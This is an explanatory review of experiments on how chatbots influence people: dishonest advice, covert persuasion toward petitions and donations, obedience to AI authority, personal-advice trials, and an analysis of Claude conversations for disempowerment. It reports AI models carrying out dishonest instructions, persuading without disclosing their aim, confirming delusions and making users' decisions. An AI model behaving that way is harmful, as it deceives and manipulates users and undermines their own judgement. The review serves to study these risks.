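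Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference, and their average report was 4.61. Participants who weren't told the source guessed it correctly only half the time. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results, but did not rerun the experiment.

In the experiment, dishonest advice worked about equally well whether a person or a program had written it. But GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and the researchers selected clear, coherent texts from both sources, so the experiment doesn't show how often a modern chatbot would encourage lying. Participants also read a fixed text and couldn't reply.

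Later studies are less consistent about whether the source matters. Maier and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which people playing economic games preferred human advice, and human advice made them more generous than AI advice did. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), a follow-up from Leib's group, tested whether advice protects people from punishment for acting selfishly. Participants read advice from a person, advice from GPT-4, or no advice, then made a selfish or generous choice, and others decided whether to punish them. According to Maier and colleagues, the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed, but not how much others paid to punish selfish behaviour.

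Other researchers reversed the roles and had people instruct the AI. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants wrote instructions for a language model or a human agent that then reported die rolls or taxable income for them. The language models, from 2023 and 2024, were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

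The same difference matters when a company instructs an adviser. A bank that wants its staff to sell a bad fund has to find people willing to recommend it, and some will refuse, complain or warn the customer. If the bank uses a model instead and the model complies, that check on the bank is gone.

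## How far a conversation can move people to act

In most of the steering experiments, participants had to choose something anyway, such as a fund or a book, and the chatbot influenced which one they chose. Getting people to do something extra is usually harder, because they can simply do nothing. Researchers have tested whether chatbots can persuade people to sign petitions and give away money, and whether people obey rules and orders from a machine.

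### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether a chatbot can get people to act. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 UK adults. Each participant got one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs, and chatted with a leading model for about seven minutes. The system prompt told the model to persuade the person to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in an active control group and chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

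After the conversation, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes could open the petition form, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and submit it. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention because it involved a minor inconvenience, mostly unwanted email.

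| Effect of the persuasive chat, compared with the neutral one | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Sent charity money to the organisation behind the petition rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) | Not measured |
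| Clicks on a dull task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The chatbots had their clearest effects on actions that required no money and little effort. The effects were modest when people had to give up part of their own bonus or keep clicking, and the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The second experiment found a larger effect on signing, but the reason is unclear because it also used newer models, different prompts and two new petitions.

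People in the control group heard nothing in favour of the petition before they saw the form, and no group was given a leaflet instead. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the effect a good leaflet would also have achieved. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, and found that the conversations had effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. This comparison is rough, because the petitions and participants differed a lot between experiments.

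### Changing minds and prompting action

The second experiment compared eight prompts for persuading people. One prompt told the model to give facts about the issue, and another to give facts about what a single person's action achieves. Five others each told it to use one strategy: to appeal to emotion, to describe participants as people who act on their values, to have them imagine regretting inaction, to lead them from small agreements to an explicit pledge, or to help them plan when and how they would sign. The eighth prompt described all these strategies and let the model mix them.

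All eight strategies increased signing. The mixed strategy raised it by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for planning and 20.6 for pledges. Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, although they were among the most effective ways to increase support for the petition. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions, where effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

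This fits the main finding of the two experiments, that a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes poorly predicted its effect on what they did. The researchers compared versions of the chatbot to see whether those that raised support the most also got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would mean they rose together perfectly and 0 would mean no such relationship.

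The first correlation is based on only 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and the second on only the eight strategies. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.55 in the first experiment, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. Error in the estimate of each version's effect also tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The correlations alone therefore can't rule out a fairly strong relationship between changing minds and prompting action.

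Comparing prompts directly gives better evidence, because each comparison uses the answers of hundreds or thousands of people. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but both raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the facts prompt did worse on signing than the others. Versions that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but did not get more of them to sign.

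One reason is that the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Suppose the nurse has always thought that disabled children should get better care but has never done anything about it. More facts can hardly increase her support, but a chatbot that asks whether she has two minutes to sign now may get her signature. Her neighbour, who had no opinion, may find the facts convincing and still not fill in the form. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation, and changing people's minds persuasion.

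An evaluator who measured only attitudes would therefore rank the fact-giving chatbot as the most influential of the eight, although it was the least effective at getting signatures. They would also miss most of the effect on people who already agreed. The researchers had not committed in advance to analyzing the results by prior support, but they checked that the pattern didn't arise merely because supporters had little room left to move up the attitude scale.

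### AI against expert persuaders

A chatbot may be persuasive and still be less persuasive than a person with the same goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models with increasingly skilled people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

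| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
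| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters argue with the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. When they returned, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved little enough that it could have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

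The AI had an advantage in speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In another version, the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and cut its replies to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims closely tracked how far people's opinions shifted. The number of accurate claims tracked it less well. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. The link between claims and opinion shifts is a correlation, and the slowed AI differed in speed, length and number of claims at once, so the experiment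 doesn't show which of these mattered most. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as debating champions who had trained against it.

The human persuaders were at some disadvantage because the chat rules stopped them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while the other person was writing. Canvassers may also be much less effective in a text chat, where they can't use their voice or read someone's face. These results can't show whether an AI would beat a canvasser at the door or a trusted friend.

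The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Claude's effect was therefore more than three times as large, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Most of the gap came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with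 the canvassers.

It is hard to tell from the petition experiments why Claude did so much better. If facts about an issue don't especially prompt action, the number of claims may not explain the donations. The researchers slowed the AI only in the experiments on attitudes, so its speed may have mattered here. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of persuasion they were asked about, with the largest difference in helping them make a concrete plan. But those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling that the conversation had been convincing.

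Most of the effect did not last. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policy proposals a second time, typically ten months after the chat, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

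The fading of a chatbot's persuasive effect matters less for decisions people can act on immediately. One conversation at the right moment can be enough to get a signature or a donation, which still counts after the enthusiasm has gone. If a chatbot persuades a nurse to change jobs, the effect can wear off during the weeks of paperwork and the notice period.

### An adviser with no goal

All these persuasive chatbots had instructions to get people to do or believe something, but the chatbot in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did not. In its system prompt, the researchers told it that a user would ask for advice about splitting a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity, and that it should stay on topic. They gave the human advisers nearly the same instructions.

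Participants trusted this chatbot far more than they trusted the human advisers, and it sided with participants more often than the human advisers did. But neither kind of adviser detectably changed how much participants gave.

The transcripts suggest why the chatbot had so little effect. When advisers named a sum, the average was £36.70 from the chatbot and £35.90 from people. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. They think it named smaller sums in conversation because it was accommodating the user's point of view.

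The small size of the experiment can't explain the contrast with Claude. Even at the upper end of its margin of error, the chatbot with no goal raised donations by only about £1, or 1% of the prize, while Claude raised them by 21% of the bonus. The most likely explanation is that a model's influence on what people do depends heavily on whether someone has told it to influence them. If so, people can trust a chatbot highly without it changing what they do, and trust ratings would be a poor measure of its influence.

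The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter:

- Claude's users were deciding about £1 that they already had, while the others were deciding about £97 that they would probably never win.
- Maier and colleagues asked people with an adviser to name a sum before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it.
- Their participants knew that they were talking to an AI, whereas Claude's users did not know what they were talking to.
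- The models, the charities and the comparison groups were different, and chats with Claude lasted more than twice as long.

A cleaner test would keep the model and task the same and randomly add or remove the goal. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues came close to this. People chose a sponsored book more than twice as often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, which supports the explanation based on goals.

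But a model without a goal can still influence people. In the South Korean pension experiment, nobody told the models what to favour, yet their recommendations shifted people's portfolios. Those participants were choosing among eleven financial products and may have had no firm view about the right mix. But most people have some idea of how much they want to give to charity, and a chatbot that hasn't been told to change it may have little effect.

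### Orders from a machine

People may also obey a machine without being persuaded, simply because it has issued a rule or an order. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, tested this with a deliberately pointless rule. Each of their 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed "Stop" and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Participants knew that nobody would punish them for breaking the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

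The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other half that another participant in online studies had chosen it. In the first group 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% in the second. The experiment was large enough that a true difference of much more than 6 percentage points is unlikely. Participants felt considerably less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant, but that did not make them less obedient overall.

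Two-thirds of participants obeyed a rule from ChatGPT that lost them money, but this mainly shows that many people follow rules. In other experiments, between about 50% and 65% of people obey similar rules, whoever sets them. The rule also appeared in the researchers' own instructions, so participants may have felt that they were obeying the researchers. The researchers paid out only one of four tasks, chosen at random, so obeying cost roughly 30 cents on average.

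Orders to hurt someone are a harder test of whether people will comply. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated a milder version with either a professor or a robot giving the orders. In both groups, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons on the fake shock generator, according to Science in Poland.

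Each group had only 20 people, and two in each refused to finish. The true rate of obedience to the robot could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the robot and the professor. As in the coin experiment, participants knew that a university had put the machine in charge.

The same team later found less obedience when the work was merely boring. They asked people to change the extensions of computer files while a robot or a human supervised. SWPS University reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. People supervised by the robot changed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human. Other research on robots is also mixed. A review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people protested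 more about a tedious task when a robot was in charge, and others with conflicting results on whether giving a robot more authority makes people comply.

People seem to follow unethical instructions at work less closely when they come from an AI than when they come from a person. In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, participants received instructions from a supervisor that was either a person or a computer program. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to propose a pay cut for a single parent. The supervisor then told them to cut the pay by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more work. Participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure to the supervisor's when the supervisor was human, and 24% when it was an AI. In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and they moved 40% of the way for a human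 supervisor and 29% for an AI.

People are also less willing to follow an AI supervisor's good advice, so their resistance to its bad instructions may not be moral. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people complied less with ethical recommendations from an AI than from a person. They attribute this to people worrying less about being judged by an AI, and found that compliance rose when the AI seemed more human. On this account, an AI supervisor has less authority than a human one, whether its instructions are good or bad.

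An AI may sway people more when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people in Russia answer moral dilemmas after hearing answers that contradicted what most people would choose. The answers came either from six actors posing as participants or from a synthetic voice that participants believed was an autonomous AI. When the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, people conformed to it about as much as to the six actors, and clearly more than when it gave only answers. The experiment had only 165 participants and used imaginary dilemmas. People also answered aloud, so some may have gone along in public without changing their minds.

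### Whether this is control

The petition chatbots fell well short of control, which would mean reliably getting people to act, even against their own aims. They raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, so about one person in five signed because of a chatbot. If the chatbots discouraged few people from signing, roughly four in five did what they would have done anyway, despite seven minutes of persuasion by a leading model.

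Most of the people the conversation moved to sign already agreed with the petition. Getting them to sign helped the organisation behind it, but it also helped them act on their own view. Talking committed supporters out of signing would be much better evidence of control, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues could not test whether the same models could do this because they told every persuasive chatbot to argue for signing.

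The index-fund experiment came closer to control, since the prompt determined what more than half of the investors chose. But they had to pick one of two funds, and most could not easily tell which was better. People are harder to influence when they can ignore a request and know what they think about it.

All these numbers are hard to apply to larger decisions because the stakes were low. Participants risked some unwanted email, part of a £1 bonus or a few coins. A person might give 21p more to a charity after a pleasant chat and still refuse to set up a monthly payment. Some participants may also have gone along out of politeness to the researchers, who were paying them. In the experiments on attitudes, an effect remained after ten months, which is evidence against mere politeness, but no such effect lasted for donations.

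The researchers also paid online workers about £12 an hour to read what the AI wrote, and few people would spend seven minutes with a campaign's chatbot unpaid. If a charity had 100,000 people on its mailing list, and all of them had the conversation and responded as in the second experiment, it would gain almost 20,000 signatures. If only 2% stayed to the end, it would gain about 400. Finding people willing to talk may therefore matter more to a campaign than finding a more persuasive model.

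A company that gave a persuasive goal to a chatbot people already use for advice would not have to pay for their attention. The nurse opens hers because she wants help, and she may return to it every day for years, so the company could try again whenever an earlier effect had faded. None of these experiments tested a chatbot with a persuasive goal over repeated conversations with people who had chosen to use it.

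## What people do with personal advice and whether it helps them

The persuasion experiments gave people a subject to discuss and mostly measured the result within minutes. To study personal advice, researchers have to let people bring their own problems and find out weeks later what they did. The UK AI Security Institute did this in a July 2025 trial with 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population.

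### Nine versions of one conversation

Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. Luettgau and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of GPT-4o for a 20-minute conversation. Eight versions discussed the participant's problem. They covered every combination of three choices in the system prompt:

- whether it stressed safe practice, drawing on methods from psychological therapy
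- whether it asked for specific steps or general advice
- whether it included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers

The conversation in the ninth version was about hobbies and interests. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their mood and health before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% came back for the last round, and dropout was similar in all nine groups, so unhappy participants dropping out is unlikely to have skewed the results much.

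### What the 75.6% counts

The advice group's following rate was 75.6%, compared with 59.5% for the hobby group. Allowing for the margin of error, this 16-point gap could be anywhere from 10 to 22 points.

GPT-4o gave the hobby group suggestions too, about 0.4 per exchange. Someone who mentions gardening, for example, will probably hear about a plant to try. The 59.5% therefore measures how often people said they acted on light suggestions about things they enjoy. How many people would have acted without any suggestion is unknown, because the hobby group never reported whether they had dealt with the problem they chose at the start.

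Nobody checked what participants had done, either. They may have misremembered or wanted to please, and their answers don't show how much of the advice they followed. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who acted on one of them might reasonably answer yes. If people have a 16% chance of acting on any one suggestion, 58% of them will act on at least one out of five, and 75% on at least one out of eight. The advisers did make more suggestions than the hobby chatbot, which could explain the whole gap between the groups. People whose conversations were denser with advice were also more likely to report following it.

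### Serious problems and high stakes

The researchers were most concerned that people followed advice almost as readily when the stakes were higher. They had a language model grade the most important suggestion in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo, and how long it would take. More than 60% of people whose advice was rated high-stakes said they had followed it. People who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to say they had followed the advice, at 62%, and those with moderately severe problems were the most likely.

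Two or three weeks is little time to carry out a high-stakes suggestion such as changing careers, so "followed" may often mean taking a first step, such as updating a CV. It is also unclear whether people should follow advice less often when the stakes are high. If a chatbot tells people with chest pains to see a doctor, we would want nearly all of them to go. The finding is worrying only if high-stakes advice is wrong more often, or if people check it no more carefully than low-stakes advice, and the trial measured neither.

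People followed the advice 77.7% of the time when the prompt included personal details, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The researchers assigned the details at random, so this is good evidence that they caused the increase, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the effect is larger in ordinary use, because commercial chatbots can remember months of conversations. Instructing the model to stress safety or to give specific steps made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice.

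Younger participants, religious believers and regular chatbot users were the most likely to report following the advice, and people more often followed suggestions that had surprised them. These are correlations, and the trial does not explain them.

### Whether people felt better

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, sleep and job satisfaction, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, which is a little under a tenth of a standard deviation if the score is scaled in the usual way. This is unsurprising, since talking about a problem for 20 minutes is less cheering than talking about a hobby. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

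People whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, but even they did no better than the hobby group.

An average can hide a few people who got much worse, so the researchers also looked at short screening tests for depression and anxiety. In each group, about 6% to 8% of people moved above the threshold for concern or got worse by a meaningful amount. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about their hobbies, so it probably reflects ordinary changes over a few weeks rather than harm from the chatbots.

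Every group in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial would have found no difference between the two kinds of conversation if both had helped or harmed people equally.

### Why followers did better

At the follow-up, well-being had risen by 0.11 more among people who said they had followed the advice than among people who said they hadn't. Those who said they had followed it also agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale.

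This does not show that the advice worked, because people chose whether to follow it. Someone who already felt ready to change might both follow the advice and feel better for other reasons. Feeling better could also make people more likely to follow the advice. If the chatbot suggests that the nurse take up running, she is more likely to start during a fortnight when she is sleeping well. And participants who guess that the researchers want a positive result may report both that they took the advice and that it helped.

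In the hobby group, people who followed the suggestions improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, a gap at least as large as the one for personal advice. A hobby tip is unlikely to improve someone's well-being as much as good advice about their marriage, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between people who follow tips and people who don't.

If following personal advice raised well-being by 0.11 and following hobby advice did nothing, the advice group should have finished about 0.756 × 0.11 = 0.08 ahead, which is outside the margin of error. But if following either kind of advice raised well-being by 0.11, the advice group would have finished only 0.16 × 0.11 = 0.02 ahead, because only 16 more people in every hundred followed their advice than in the hobby group. That difference is too small for the trial to have detected. The trial is therefore decent evidence against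 a special benefit from personal advice, but it doesn't show whether acting on sensible suggestions of any kind helps people.

### The safety filter

Participants used GPT-4o with an added filter that the public did not have. A second, smaller model checked each reply before the participant saw it. If it classified the reply as potentially harmful, the system replaced it with a newly generated one. The researchers trained this filter on examples graded by clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors.

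After checking the flagged replies by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. Blocking so few messages can't have changed the average results much. But the filter removed the replies most likely to cause serious harm, so we can't learn much from the trial about how often an unfiltered chatbot causes it. The count also leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. What counts as harmful is partly a matter of opinion, since the experts who graded the examples often disagreed.

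The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution and did not recruit people in crisis. Their results apply to ordinary adults having one conversation.

### The larger version with newer models

The team has since extended the trial to 6,474 people and three models: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The results barely changed. *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) reports that between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. More than 65% followed high-stakes advice. As before, well-being was lower straight after a conversation about a problem than after one about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up.

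*AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026) gives further details of this version, dated August 26, 2026. People followed advice about health most often (70.9%), then relationships (64.5%) and careers (61.4%). All three figures are below the overall range, so the researchers must have calculated them for a different set of participants. People followed advice slightly less often as problems became more important, which suggests that they take some account of the stakes. The filter flagged 0.33% of replies, and without it 73 people would have seen at least one flagged reply.

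The larger version makes it less likely that the first result was specific to GPT-4o. However, it is not an independent replication, because the same team used the same design, which again compared participants with a hobby group and relied on their own reports of what they had done.

### Other evidence on well-being

People who ask AI for personal advice tend to like it. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a UK poll released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Among adults who had taken a personal or relationship problem to AI, more than half thought it had helped them more than friends or family had. The poll could overstate satisfaction if people who tried AI once and disliked it are less likely to remember asking. It also measured people's opinions of the advice, not how their problems turned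 out.

Experienced advisers who don't know the source also rate AI advice highly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people who give everyday advice at work, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Some were the forum's top-voted replies, and others came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters preferred both models' replies to the best human comment, and by a wider margin when asked which would do the most good in the long run. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on most measures.

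GPT-4o produced no lasting gain in the first AI Security Institute trial, so advice can impress experienced readers without making its recipients measurably happier. One possible reason is that most people already know roughly what they should do about their sleep or their temper but find it hard to keep doing it, and a single conversation doesn't help much with that.

Trials that measure mood right after a conversation have had more encouraging results. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot and felt better than people who spent the same time writing in a journal. The AI Security Institute's follow-up suggests that such gains fade within weeks.

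Repeated conversations don't clearly help more than single ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of a model adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. The model had no discernible effect on emotional health, and the margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way rules out all but tiny effects. After the month, people assigned to emotional conversations had somewhat worse emotional health than people assigned to conversations on other subjects. A single conversation did not produce this difference.

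An AI app designed to support well-being may help a little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which students at several institutions used one such app, Flourish. Their loneliness and sense of belonging improved by only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, which few students would notice.

One recent experiment comes closer to the missing comparison with having no chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from the chatbot.

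Most of these people used AI mainly for work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personal advice. But it suggests a harm that a trial comparing two kinds of chat can't detect. If the nurse asks a chatbot about the clinic instead of asking her sister, she may get better advice but miss an evening together.

### Letting the model decide

All these studies measure whether advice makes people feel better. Someone could feel better and still have let a chatbot settle questions that only they can answer, such as whether a partner treats them well enough. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in two public collections of chatbot conversations, with about 68,000 prompts. People increasingly handed personal judgements and decisions to the model between 2023 and 2026, and younger users did so more than older ones.

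The same researchers analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers had donated from their chat histories. The volunteers often hadn't realised how much they used chatbots in this way, and many were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. People willing to share their chat histories are hardly typical, but the volunteers' surprise is another reason to doubt what people report about their own reliance on AI.

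However, whether people accept moral advice depends partly on its content. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave poor reasons.

The largest study of this behaviour comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if their beliefs about reality become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer match their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers measured disempowerment potential instead, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They distinguish three kinds:

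- *Reality distortion.* The nurse suspects that her colleagues are plotting to force her out, and the chatbot agrees without any evidence.
- *Value judgement distortion.* She asks whether she is a bad person for leaving her patients, and takes the chatbot's verdict as final.
- *Action distortion.* She asks it what to do about the job, and what to say to her manager, and does exactly as it says.

No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as most requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then used written definitions to rate each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group without identifying anyone.

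| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The model confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the model |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to it, across several parts of life |

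These rates are approximate and come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Action distortion is the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. Many people ask a chatbot to make a particular decision for them, but very few let it direct their lives in general.

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or society and culture. The share was below 1% in software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An average over all of Claude's traffic therefore greatly understates the problem among people asking for personal advice. Potential was also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About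 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### Scripts and regrets

In the most common form of action distortion, Claude wrote a complete script for the user. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users appeared to send these messages with little or no change and return immediately for the next one. In another group, Claude described users' partners as toxic or manipulative after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships based on that description.

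Some users later regretted sending the messages. They made remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and described arguments, rejections and being blocked. The classifiers found signs that a distorted action had actually taken place in 0.018% of conversations (about 1 in 5,600), and that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100). Most people in the second group never expressed regret, presumably because they still held the belief.

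In nearly all these cases, the user asked for the script or the verdict and Claude supplied it. These users deferred to Claude, but Claude didn't control them, since it wasn't steering them towards an outcome of its own. Their deference still matters for control, because someone who sends whatever the chatbot writes would also send what a company had instructed the chatbot to write.

The researchers applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but not when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore learn about some messages that users regretted, but rarely about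 users' false beliefs.

Training on such ratings could lead future models to take over more decisions. To test this, the researchers had Claude invent 3,600 prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then had a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies, pick the best. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the average reply, so Anthropic's training seemed to neither encourage nor discourage the behaviour on these prompts.

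The rated conversations also suggest that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed too. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, users will send fewer complaints about bad code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

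### From potential to harm

High potential doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor. Doctors have the power to do harm because they control the treatment and much of what patients know about it, but most patients benefit from going. Similarly, someone who freezes whenever she has to write a difficult message may be glad of a script that says what she means. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have believed or done without Claude. A person with a delusion might have found confirmation elsewhere, or a friend might have talked them out of it.

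The researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also make the counts too high. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe reality distortion is so rare that if the classifier wrongly found it in just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate.

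The results may not apply to other chatbots. Claude's users do a lot of programming, and the study covered only its consumer service. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would probably have higher overall rates even if it behaved like Claude. Other models also behave differently, and some may be quicker to agree or to take charge. The study's prompts are public, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own data.

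Even a very low rate adds up to many conversations on a popular chatbot. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day with the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion, 48,000 for value judgement distortion and 17,000 for action distortion. One conversation can count in more than one category, so the daily total would be between 76,000 and about 140,000.

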